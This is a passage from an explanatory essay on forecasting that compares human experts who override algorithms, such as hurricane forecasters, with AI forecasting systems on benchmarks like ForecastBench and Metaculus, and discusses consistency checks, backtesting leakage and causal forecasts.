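For their statistical test, they paired students with almost identical records and randomly swapped the advisers' actions within the pairs, so that one student's record now showed the help the other had received. If the advisers' choices carried no information beyond the records and made no difference to the students, the swapped data should predict grades and re-enrolment as well as the real data did. For five of the 20 kinds of action, the real data predicted better. Those five made up 67% of everything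 the advisers did, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of the advisers' actions were potentially "expertly targeted".

The two-thirds figure isn't a success rate, however, because Schechtman and colleagues prove that data of this kind can't establish expertise. Other explanations fit equally well. For instance, students who ask for a timetable may already be planning to return next term. Three of the five kinds of action were associated with worse results, which could mean that the advisers found students in trouble or that their advice did harm. The advisers' notes mention money problems and personal circumstances, which makes the first explanation more plausible. The test also compared the advisers only with what the university knew when each student enrolled, so an adviser could have passed it by reacting to last term's grades, which are easy to give to software.

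The judges and inspectors were trying to predict better than a system, whereas the advisers could accept a warning that a student was at risk and use what they learned in conversation to choose a response. Such private information is valuable even when the forecast is correct.

### Hurricane forecasters

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center do try to predict better than their systems, and they have a much better record than the judges. Every six hours during a storm, they consult many computer models and issue an official forecast of its path and strongest winds up to five days ahead. Their forecast doesn't affect the storm, so selective labels are not a problem, and the Center checks its forecasts against what happened.

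In 2025 the Center used AI models in its live forecasting for the first time. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the official forecasts with the models on the same occasions. The forecasters easily beat most of the traditional models. Five days ahead, their average error for the position of Atlantic storms was 169 nautical miles, compared with 362 for the US government's main global weather model. Up to four days ahead, they also beat the Center's methods for combining several models.

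Google DeepMind's AI model was a tougher opponent. The table gives average errors, so lower numbers are better.

| | Official, 3 days ahead | DeepMind, 3 days ahead | Official, 5 days ahead | DeepMind, 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic storm position (nautical miles) | 81.4 | 66.5 | 168.5 | 173.1 |
| Eastern Pacific storm position (nautical miles) | 52.6 | 45.3 | 111.9 | 87.3 |
| Atlantic wind speed (knots) | 14.6 | 14.6 | 20.4 | 21.9 |
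| Eastern Pacific wind speed (knots) | 10.5 | 12.9 | 14.2 | 16.7 |

Cangialosi and colleagues write that the model "slightly outperformed" the forecasters on the paths of Atlantic storms up to three days ahead. This understates the gap, since the model's errors were 15–18% smaller from one to three days ahead. The National Weather Service, which the Center belongs to, has encouraged the public to focus on the official forecast on the grounds that it surpasses any individual model. That was a fair claim about the older models, but it doesn't fit DeepMind's results for storm paths in 2025.

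The forecasters would have predicted most paths more accurately by copying DeepMind's model, but they had little reason to know that at the time. They had never used it in a live season before, and it wasn't available for the first few storms. The comparison is also small, since the five-day figures for the Atlantic come from 59 forecasts, many of them for the same storms. For Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, copying the model would have made little difference, because its path forecasts were about as good as the official ones or slightly better. Slides from NOAA, the Weather Service's parent agency, show that the official forecast four days before landfall was off by only 11 nautical miles.

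By 2026 the forecasters had a season's evidence about DeepMind's model, but it still did better than they did. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, for storms up to 6 September. The model had predicted paths more accurately than the official forecasts and every other publicly available model. People may no longer have an advantage at predicting where a hurricane will go.

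Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center may still have an advantage in predicting how strong a storm will be. In 2025 their official wind forecasts were roughly as accurate as DeepMind's in the Atlantic and more accurate in the eastern Pacific. They have also done well at predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots within a day. From 2023 to 2025, they caught more of these cases than the models did, and had a better ratio of correct predictions to misses and false alarms. But the Center added DeepMind's model to its guidance only in 2025, so the forecasters mainly outperformed older models.

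### When an override is likely to help

People need private information to improve on a good system, but having it is not enough. All the bail judges could see facts that the algorithm ignored, but only about a tenth of them used those facts well. The information has to be specific and closely related to the outcome. If the official at the river knows that workmen raised the embankment last month, and that the system's data predates the work, he has information comparable to the broken leg. If he just finds 20% hard to believe, he has no more to go on than an inspector with a favourite rule of thumb.

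Feedback probably helps people learn which of their reasons for overriding a system are good. Hurricane forecasters find out within five days how accurate they were. Their superiors also set a target for the average error in two-day forecasts of Atlantic storm positions. In 2025 the target was 52 nautical miles, and the forecasters' average error was 53.4. A bail judge, by contrast, may hear about a released defendant who commits a violent crime, but she never learns whether someone she detained would have behaved well.

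Quick feedback doesn't solve this if it covers only the options people chose. The restaurant inspectors saw immediately what was wrong with each kitchen they visited, but learned nothing about the ones they skipped. However, none of these studies varied only the feedback, so we can only infer its importance by comparing very different jobs.

How often people override a system also depends on what happens to them if they are wrong. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation in only some cases. In marginal cases, judges made lenient decisions 30–40% more often when the algorithm recommended leniency. Albright thinks the recommendations may have changed the consequences judges face for certain decisions. For example, a judge might expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if the algorithm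 had recommended it. Such a judge could follow the algorithm without believing it, or override it to protect herself.

Pressure from other people can spoil an expert's judgement even when she has useful knowledge. Some of the car-parts retailer's stores belonged to independent owners, who were careful with their cash and suspected that the model was a ploy to sell them more stock. FM Magazine reports that managers overrode the model about equally often for these stores and for the company's own. But 37% of the overrides for independent stores reduced the stock the model recommended, compared with 7% for company stores. The managers often left out parts that would probably have sold.

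Supply-chain forecasters tend to err in the other direction. Robert Fildes and colleagues (2009) examined how companies adjusted computer forecasts of demand for their products, and found that upward adjustments helped less than downward ones. This looks like wishful thinking, since companies generally hope to sell more. In both cases, the less reliable changes moved the forecast in the direction people wanted, which was down for the store owners and up for the companies. An override therefore deserves more trust when it goes against what the person making it hopes for.

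Alexander's rejection of the 1% forecast for an AI treaty does badly by these standards. He wanted the treaty, he may not get clear feedback for years, and he offered a general doubt about unusual events instead of a specific fact about the two governments. The car-parts study gives him some support, because managers there improved on the model when it had little history to learn from, and an AI treaty of this kind has no history. But those managers had their own knowledge to use instead. The lack of history is a reason to be less certain of the 1%, but it doesn't by itself make a treaty more likely.

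## How accurate are AI forecasters now?

Companies usually turn a general-purpose language model such as ChatGPT or Claude into a forecaster by adding a scaffold, a program that guides the model through a long research process, gives it search tools and has it pass parts of the work to other copies of itself. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's system had started three of these copies and read 16 websites two minutes into a question about colds.

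### From question to probability

An AI forecaster starts by researching the question. The company Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries for each, and filters out irrelevant or outdated results. This research can cover more than a person would have time for. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, describes Preseen's system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and following Vatican newsletters for another.

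The system also needs a starting point, usually a base rate, which is the frequency of similar events in the past. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts and runs tournaments, has its own simple bots, and *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) prints their instructions. Each bot must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the event could happen, and one way it could fail to happen. The bots are also told that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

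FutureSearch's reasoning about colds followed this pattern. Fifty years of work on a vaccine had failed, and halving the rate of colds would require several things to go right, including a scientific breakthrough and the public's willingness to use the product. The chance that every step succeeds falls quickly as steps are added. If three steps each have a 40% chance, given that the earlier ones succeed, the chance that all three succeed is only 6.4%.

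Most systems then make several forecasts and combine them, so some of the errors cancel out. Suppose one run gives 60%, another gives 90%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085, but the average forecast of 75% scores a better 0.0625. Runs of the same model tend to share mistakes, so many builders mix models from different companies. In Cassi's system, another model analyses the others' reasoning and produces the final forecast.

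Some builders recalibrate the system's final probability to correct for errors in its past forecasts. One common method converts the probability to odds, raises the odds to a power, and converts back. If events that a system puts at 80% have been happening about 89% of the time, a power of 1.5 corrects the forecast by turning odds of 4 to 1 (80%) into 8 to 1 (about 89%). An overconfident system needs a power below 1. When Metaculus tried this kind of correction on bots' forecasts from two tournaments, the bots' average Brier score on yes-or-no questions improved by 0.016.

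### The claim of parity

The best human forecasters were clearly ahead until recently. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, and the superforecasters beat the best model by more than luck could plausibly explain. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10–15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected 1–2. If ForecastBench results kept improving in a straight line, AI would match top forecasters in November 2026.

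The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced likely parity in July 2026. ForecastBench's questions all concern events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have learned the answers in training, as Epoch AI points out. This makes the result more trustworthy than earlier claims of parity, which mostly relied on old questions whose answers could appear in a model's training data or search results.

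Half of the questions in each round are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents for a $1 contract implies a probability of about 36%. AI has an advantage on dataset questions because it can process many figures quickly. Market questions more often need judgement about a one-off event.

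The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table that covers only those questions. Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

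The Institute tested whether luck could explain the gap in overall score between each leading system and the superforecasters. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they conclude that a difference is real. These results therefore don't show that either side is better, but a real, modest difference could easily give a p-value of 0.14, so they don't prove that the two are equal.

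### An old human baseline

The human forecasts in this comparison are from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. AI systems have been answering different questions since then. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it benefits if they win, but the Institute itself warns that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

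To compare forecasters who answered different market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score from each forecaster's. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, reports that superforecasters scored 0.083 on the 57 settled market questions from 2024, beating the market's 0.100 by about 0.017. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022 on a different set of questions.

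This is a fair comparison only if the market was equally hard to beat in both sets. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had an unusual mix of close and near-certain questions and found that the mix made almost no difference. But markets may have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because AI systems now trade on them. If so, Cassi's lead over the market is more impressive than the superforecasters' lead.

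ForecastBench's published scores add to the confusion because they can change even when the forecasts don't. They run from 0 to 100, with higher scores better, and someone who always said 50% would get 50. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported that in April the superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi's system had 76.6. The superforecasters' forecasts were the same ones from 2024. Their score fell because the scale depends on how difficult the whole pool of questions is, and the pool had become harder.

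### Copying the market

For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. The superforecasters saw these prices too. A system could therefore score well by repeating the price, and Good Judgment notes that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, were almost perfectly correlated (0.994) with the prices it was shown.

Dominus calculates that copying the market price would have scored 70.93 in August. Three quarters of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better. The Institute's own basic models, which have no access to news, scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Almost all their apparent skill therefore came from the price, and they would have scored higher by copying it unchanged.

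In a stricter test of 527 entrants, 442 did worse than the market, and none reliably beat it once Dominus accounted for the lucky results expected among so many. The test used the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and more accurate than the price the entrants were given. Dominus describes it as the price they were given, which makes the test sound easier than it was.

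Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 when tested individually. Dominus argues that testing them individually is fair because the parity dispute had already singled them out. So the finding about market prices counts against human experts about as much as against the best AI. Copying can't explain Cassi's score, since even copying the newer price would have earned only about 72. The results give no reason to consult most of the other entrants instead of looking up the price.

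Evidence from outside ForecastBench is mixed. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market but relied heavily on market prices. The superforecasters were more confident than the market that the Fed would cut rates in September 2025, and they were right, though one correct call proves little. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch bets on the prediction market Kalshi when its AI thinks the price is wrong, and that its $100,000 portfolio grew by 6% between June and September 2026. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. These profits would be hard to earn by copying market prices, but people who win large sums are also the most likely to talk about it.

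### Contests against live opponents

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal tournament in which people and AI systems answer the same questions. In the one that ended in September 2026, AI systems came first, second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants, the first time an AI had won. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

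The Cup is weaker evidence that AI forecasters match top humans than it looks, because the world's best forecasters don't necessarily enter. It also gives the most points to whoever stays closest to the truth for longest, which probably helps programs that can update their forecasts at any hour. Metaculus (2026) lists the next Cup as running until 1 January 2027.

Metaculus also runs a more careful comparison, in which it pays ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, to answer a random sample of the questions in its bot tournament. They have three days for each question and can see and discuss one another's forecasts, which are hidden from the bots. Metaculus then compares their combined forecast with that of the ten bots that did best on the questions outside the sample. This addresses much of Good Judgment's complaint, since the human forecasts are current and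 the forecasters work as a group.

The score for a question is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability), where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. A negative average means the professionals were more accurate. For each average, the last column of the table shows the probability the bots would have given the correct answer if the professionals had given it 80%.

| Season | Bots' average score | Could luck explain the gap? | Bots' equivalent of 80% |
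|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Unlikely | 71% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | Possibly | 73% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Unlikely | 67% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Unlikely | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | Yes | 79.0% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Yes | 79.8% |

Professional forecasters have won every season, but their lead has almost disappeared. Wilson (2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the latest gap in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, so the result is very close to a tie. The spring comparison used 99 questions, and the margin of error for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to +2.37, so the professionals could have been somewhat better or the bots slightly better.

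Individual results still favour humans a little. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, compared with nine in the spring. Only the best bots are this good. When Metaculus combined all 274 bots from the summer, they scored −12.08 against the professionals, so an AI forecaster picked at random may not be as accurate as the ones in the headlines.

Professional forecasters in these contests now use AI to search for information. A tie between them and an AI forecaster therefore doesn't show how well people would do without AI.

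The Forecasting Research Institute has promised a new round of superforecasters' predictions for autumn 2026, which would replace the 2024 baseline. As of early December, it did not appear to have published any results from that round.

### A prediction that AI would not pull ahead

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly teams of humans using simple automated tools. They argued that much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance events that nobody can foresee, and that trained people already forecast almost as accurately as possible.

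Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far. The professionals at Metaculus are roughly the sort of team they had in mind, and the bots have not beaten these professionals in any season. The Cup doesn't refute the prediction, because its questions went well beyond geopolitics and not all of its human entrants were trained forecasters. But a test that covered only geopolitics would be better evidence than any of these mixed contests.

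Some people who expected humans to stay ahead have changed their minds. Telling the Future said in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but now says they are close. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not be much better than trained humans. If they are right, AI should improve rapidly until it reaches that level and then slow down. The results so far fit that pattern, but they would look the same if AI were about to overtake people. Results from the next few seasons should help show which is happening.

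Ordinary forecasters had room to improve. Research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2015), cited in the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could tell what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as well as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Nobody knows how much a forecaster could improve on that.

Even if AI forecasters only ever matched human superforecasters, they would make a practical difference because they are much cheaper and faster. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes about ten minutes. At that price, a town like the one by the river could afford a new forecast every morning.

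### Where the record is thin

Nearly all this evidence concerns events a few months away. Metaculus's tournaments last about four months, and the companies are too new to have long track records. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people are still better at long-range forecasts, but this is his judgement, since nobody has tested it rigorously. The Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts (the probability of one event if another happens) than on ordinary questions.

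Accuracy on rare events is hard to measure even over short periods, because the Brier score barely penalizes mistakes about them. On average, a wrong probability worsens the score by the square of its distance from the true chance. If a flood has a 5% chance and a system forecasts 1%, the average penalty is only 0.0016. That is about a third of the difference between Cassi's and the superforecasters' margins over the market, a difference already too small to show who was better. Yet the mistake would reverse the decision of an official who evacuates when the chance reaches 3%.

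Checking calibration can reveal such errors, but only with many comparable forecasts. Finding out which of the two forecasts for the treaty, 1% or 2.2%, was better calibrated would take several hundred questions with similarly low probabilities.

Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so one of the answers is improbable. Dominus found that the average entrant did worst relative to the market on these questions, though the pattern was much weaker among the best entrants. But many of these questions are probably close to being settled, so results on them are weak evidence of how well AI can forecast a disaster or a treaty with no precedent.

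Skilled forecasters have their worst record on AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reviews forecasts that 169 superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

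These figures give some support to Alexander's claim that AI experts had predicted AI better than superforecasters, although both groups thought the result very unlikely. Across all 38 questions in the report, the two groups were about equally accurate.

One surprise at 2.3% could be bad luck, but forecasters have kept erring in the same direction. According to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published on Astral Codex Ten in November 2026, leading humans and AI systems have underestimated AI's progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Alexander counts this among their failures. Silver's forecast that AI would take 10–15 years to match top forecasters also looks far too slow.

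Some of the experts Alexander spoke to don't think this shows a flaw in forecasting methods. Different AI abilities tend to improve together, so a forecaster who misjudges the overall pace will get many questions wrong at once, and those misses may amount to one large mistake. Others suspect that the usual method, starting from a base rate and adjusting slightly, is unsuited to AI. It works well when the world changes slowly, but it will lag behind a technology that improves unusually fast. Instructions to favour the status quo, like those given to the Metaculus bots, could cause the same error in an AI forecaster.

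Telling a system to assume that AI will advance quickly doesn't solve the problem. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that the system then raises its estimates on every question about AI without really working out what fast progress would imply.

This gives Alexander a better reason to doubt the treaty forecast than the strangeness of the question alone, because the chance of a treaty to slow down AI depends partly on how fast AI advances. But he can't tell from this whether 1% is too low or too high. Faster progress might frighten the two governments into an agreement, or it might make each more determined to get ahead of the other.

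## How can a forecast be checked when its outcome is distant or depends on what people do?

Nobody can score a forecast about whether the rate of colds will halve by 2040 until then, and the treaty question could stay open for years too. In the meantime, users can check whether a system's forecasts are consistent with each other, or test how well it predicts events that have already happened. Other forecasts are hard to check because people respond to them and change the outcome.

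### Do the forecasts fit together?

Suppose the official at the river asks a system about the coming winter, and it gives a 60% chance of a flood, a 40% chance of a flood with heavy snow, and a 30% chance of a flood without heavy snow. Any flood comes either with heavy snow or without it, so the last two figures should add up to the first. They add up to 70%, so at least one of the three is wrong. The official can work this out in the autumn, although he can't tell which figure to change.

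Anyone who had to take bets at these odds would lose money. If each forecast is the price of a $1 contract in a prediction market, a bettor can buy the flood contract for 60 cents and sell the other two for 40 and 30 cents, which puts her 10 cents ahead. If the river floods, she collects $1 on the first contract and pays out $1 on one of the others. If it doesn't, nobody pays anything, so she keeps the 10 cents in both cases. Statisticians call a set of bets with a guaranteed profit a Dutch book, and Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the forecasts break the rules of probability.

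In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed checks of this kind for systems whose individual answers people can't judge. They ran four checks on two of OpenAI's language models. The table shows how often each model failed badly.

| What should hold | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 53% | 11% |
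| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 31% | 13% |
| Predicted sporting records don't get worse over time, and running totals don't fall | 42% | 16% |
| The chance of A times the chance of B if A happens equals the chance of B times the chance of A if B happens | 69% | 59% |

In the last row, both products are the chance that A and B both happen. A gap of 4 percentage points counted as a bad failure there, compared with 20 points in the first two rows, so the 59% overstates how much worse GPT-4 did there than in the other rows.

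Newer models still fail such checks. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used ten checks and counted a model as failing if its forecasts were at least as inconsistent as giving two parties a 50% and a 60% chance of winning the same election. OpenAI's o1-mini failed one of these checks on 58% of questions from forecasting sites.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and versions of GPT-5.6, on questions about daily share prices. They measured inconsistency as the profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked, which ranged from about 0.2 cents against the most consistent model to 20 cents against the least. Even the most consistent model, GPT-OSS-120B, became less consistent when the user mentioned that her phone battery was at 70%, but it was almost perfectly consistent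 when it answered all 14 related questions together. Asking related questions together is an easy precaution, though it may only make the answers consistent with each other, not more accurate.

More consistent models tend to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar found that ranking models by consistency gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score. In Paleka and colleagues' tests, checks on conditional probabilities correlated best with accuracy, while the simple check that the probabilities of an event happening and not happening add up to 100% sometimes didn't correlate with it at all. But stronger models may simply be better at both consistency and accuracy. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, the forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate.

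The flood example shows why. The official could make his three forecasts agree by raising the first to about 63% and lowering the others to about 37% and 27%. Nobody could then make a Dutch book against him, but he would have learned nothing new about the river. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) got better results by training a language model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise them together. This removed 82–90% of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138. Most of the improvement in accuracy disappeared when the model wasn't given the reasoning. In the same comparison, a language model without this training made the forecasts perfectly consistent but 4% less accurate.

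Improving a model's accuracy seems to improve its consistency more reliably than the reverse. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes research in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts also made it more consistent, though consistency was not a training goal.

Forecasts can also be consistent and badly wrong. A system that gave 70%, 40% and 30% for the three flood questions would pass the check, and so would one that gave 7%, 4% and 3%, but they can't both be right about the same river. Someone who answers 50% to every question passes seven of Paleka and colleagues' ten checks. So if FutureSearch's system gave a 1% chance of a treaty and a 99% chance of no treaty, Alexander would learn very little from the fact that they add up to 100%. He would learn more from a failure. If the system gave a 1% chance of a treaty and a 3% chance of a treaty that follows a deadly AI accident,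 he would have good reason to distrust both numbers without waiting years for the outcome.

### Testing on the past

Another way to avoid waiting is backtesting, in which a researcher gives a system only the information available at some past date, asks it to predict what happened next, and scores the answers immediately. In principle, she could test thirty-year forecasts by setting the date at 1990. But the test is fair only if no knowledge of later events leaks into the system, and researchers have found such leaks very hard to prevent.

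The first problem is that a model may have already seen the outcome in training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models about 470 questions and told them to use only what people knew before January 2023. The models had probably seen the answers to some of these questions in training, while the rest were about events after all their training data ended. The models were much more accurate on the questions whose answers they had probably seen, and the instruction removed only 48% of the gap. Their written reasoning hardly ever mentioned later events, so a reader would have missed the problem.

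Even a faint memory of the outcome can improve a model's score a lot. Suppose a model would have given a 40% forecast without any memory of an event that did happen, but a half-remembered news story raises the forecast to 70%, halfway to certainty. Its Brier score falls from 0.36 to 0.09. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this is three quarters of the improvement the model would get from remembering the answer perfectly.

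Search engines can also leak answers when a forecaster is tested on past questions. Researchers often use a date filter to hide recent pages, but publishers update old pages, and old articles can appear beside new headlines. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that at least one page gave away the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. On 93 of the questions with leaks, a model scored 0.108 with the most revealing pages and 0.242 with clean ones (lower is better). The second score is barely better than always saying 50%, so almost all the model's apparent skill came from the leaks.

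Stricter filtering reduces leaks. *OracleProto* (2026) reports that only 137 of 10,000 search results still leaked after its filters. At that rate, a system that read 212 sources, the number FutureSearch's system cited for the colds question, would still come across about three leaks, though they might not give away the answer. An unusually good score can be a sign of leakage. In *ForecastGym* (2026), a Gemini model using one provider's date-filtered results scored 0.080, better than the market did on live evidence.

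A test question can reveal its own answer if the forecaster knows that the answer is already settled. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will discover alien life before 2040. If he already knows the answer, it must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could be sure that it was no. A more realistic example is a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can infer that she died before then, because otherwise the question would still be open. At least 3.8% of the questions in one widely used set had a flaw of this sort.

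It is also hard to tell afterwards how much leakage a test had. The usual method is to check whether a model does better on events from before its training data ended than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie tried a version of this on five leading models, using only questions settled after each model's training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers. Four still did better on the earlier questions, so a researcher using the usual method would have wrongly suspected leakage. A model's background knowledge is more current for events soon after its training data ends, which is a legitimate advantage.

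Some of Li and colleagues' best evidence of leaked answers comes from comparing two models. On questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better), although they were about equally good on later questions. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to leakage because DeepSeek's training data ran to around the end of 2024, while GPT-5.1's stopped in September. But DeepSeek would also have had fresher background knowledge, so leakage may explain only part of the gap.

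Zhang and Stadie prove that a model's scores alone can't show whether it remembered the answers or predicted them, however many questions it answers. They recommend checking for a sudden drop in accuracy exactly where the training data ends, or comparing the model with an older one that couldn't have seen the answers. With these methods they found no significant leakage in five models that the usual method would have flagged.

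On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says he would ideally test long-range forecasting by removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI and then asking it about the decades after its knowledge ends. Researchers can't reliably make a model forget, but they can train a new one only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes such a model and tests whether it can recall events from after 1913, which would show that later information had leaked into its training. Passing that test means little unless the model can also recall earlier events, since a model that recalls nothing would pass too. Even if such a model forecast the twentieth century well, that would be only indirect evidence about FutureSearch's system, which uses much newer models and searches the web.

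### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome given that some event happens, whatever caused the event. A causal forecast is the probability of an outcome if somebody takes a given action and the rest of the situation stays the same. Made-up numbers for Alexander's example of Democrats choosing between a socialist and a rival candidate show how much the two can differ.

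| Chance of winning the presidency | Socialist | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| In an economic crisis | 70% | 80% |
| With no crisis | 30% | 40% |

The rival is more likely to win whether or not there is a crisis. Suppose a crisis is 50% likely, and the party would nominate the socialist 80% of the time in a crisis and 20% of the time otherwise. If a forecaster learns that the party has nominated the socialist, the chance of a crisis rises to 80%, and a crisis helps either candidate. The conditional forecasts are therefore 62% for the socialist (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%) and 48% for the rival (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40%). The causal forecasts keep the chance of a crisis at 50% for both candidates, which gives 50% for the socialist and 60% for the rival. A party that chose by the conditional forecasts would pick the weaker candidate, even though those forecasts are correct and would pass any consistency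 check.

Causal forecasts are much harder to score. When a party nominates one candidate, nobody sees how the other would have done. Prediction markets can't solve this problem, because a contract has to depend on something people can observe. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested asking an AI forecaster the causal question directly. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute weren't enthusiastic when he put the idea to them.

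The experts pointed out that a system can build a causal forecast from many conditional ones. In the example, it would forecast each candidate's chances with and without a crisis, then weight the two situations the same way for both candidates. Ten yes-or-no conditions would produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human, but for an AI they would only cost more to run. At least one company tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method fails if the system leaves out something that affects both the choice and the result. It can also fail if the system includes too much. For example, if nominating the socialist would drive away donors, holding donations fixed would hide part of the effect of nominating her.

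This approach also relies on good conditional forecasts. About a year ago, the Institute found that AI systems were weak at these and seemed not to fully understand the concept. GPT-4's frequent failures in the last row of Fluri and colleagues' table suggest a similar weakness. The experts told Alexander that they expect gradual improvement and that AI is probably still worse at this than top superforecasters. The Institute is working on a better test.

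The Institute plans to test causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilizations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play it forward many times to see what the alternative would have led to. Alexander concedes that the real world is harder to predict than the game, but he hopes the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting will be similar in both. That is far from certain, because a game has fixed rules and a complete record of its starting position, while a forecaster advising a party may not know which conditions matter.

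### Forecasts that change the outcome

A causal forecast treats an action as what changes the outcome, and publishing a forecast is also an action. A forecast is self-altering if its publication or use changes the chance of the event. For example, a forecast that gives a high chance of flooding may persuade a town to strengthen its embankment, which makes a flood less likely.

A public forecast can be accurate even if people react to it, as two papers from 1954 showed. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani argued that a forecaster who knows how people will react can allow for it. Herbert Simon made a similar argument about election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the expected winner or towards the underdog.

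Suppose a forecaster considers every forecast from 0% to 100%, and the true chance that would result from publishing each one. At 0%, the true chance can't be lower than the forecast, and at 100% it can't be higher. If the true chance changes smoothly as the forecast rises, the two must be equal at some number in that range, and that forecast will still be right after people react to it.

Suppose a town works harder on its embankment when the published flood forecast is higher, so that the chance of a flood is 0.8 minus 0.6 times the forecast. If the forecaster publishes 80%, the town works hard and the chance falls to 32%. If she then publishes 32%, the town does less and the chance rises to about 61%. But if she publishes 50%, the chance is 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 50%.

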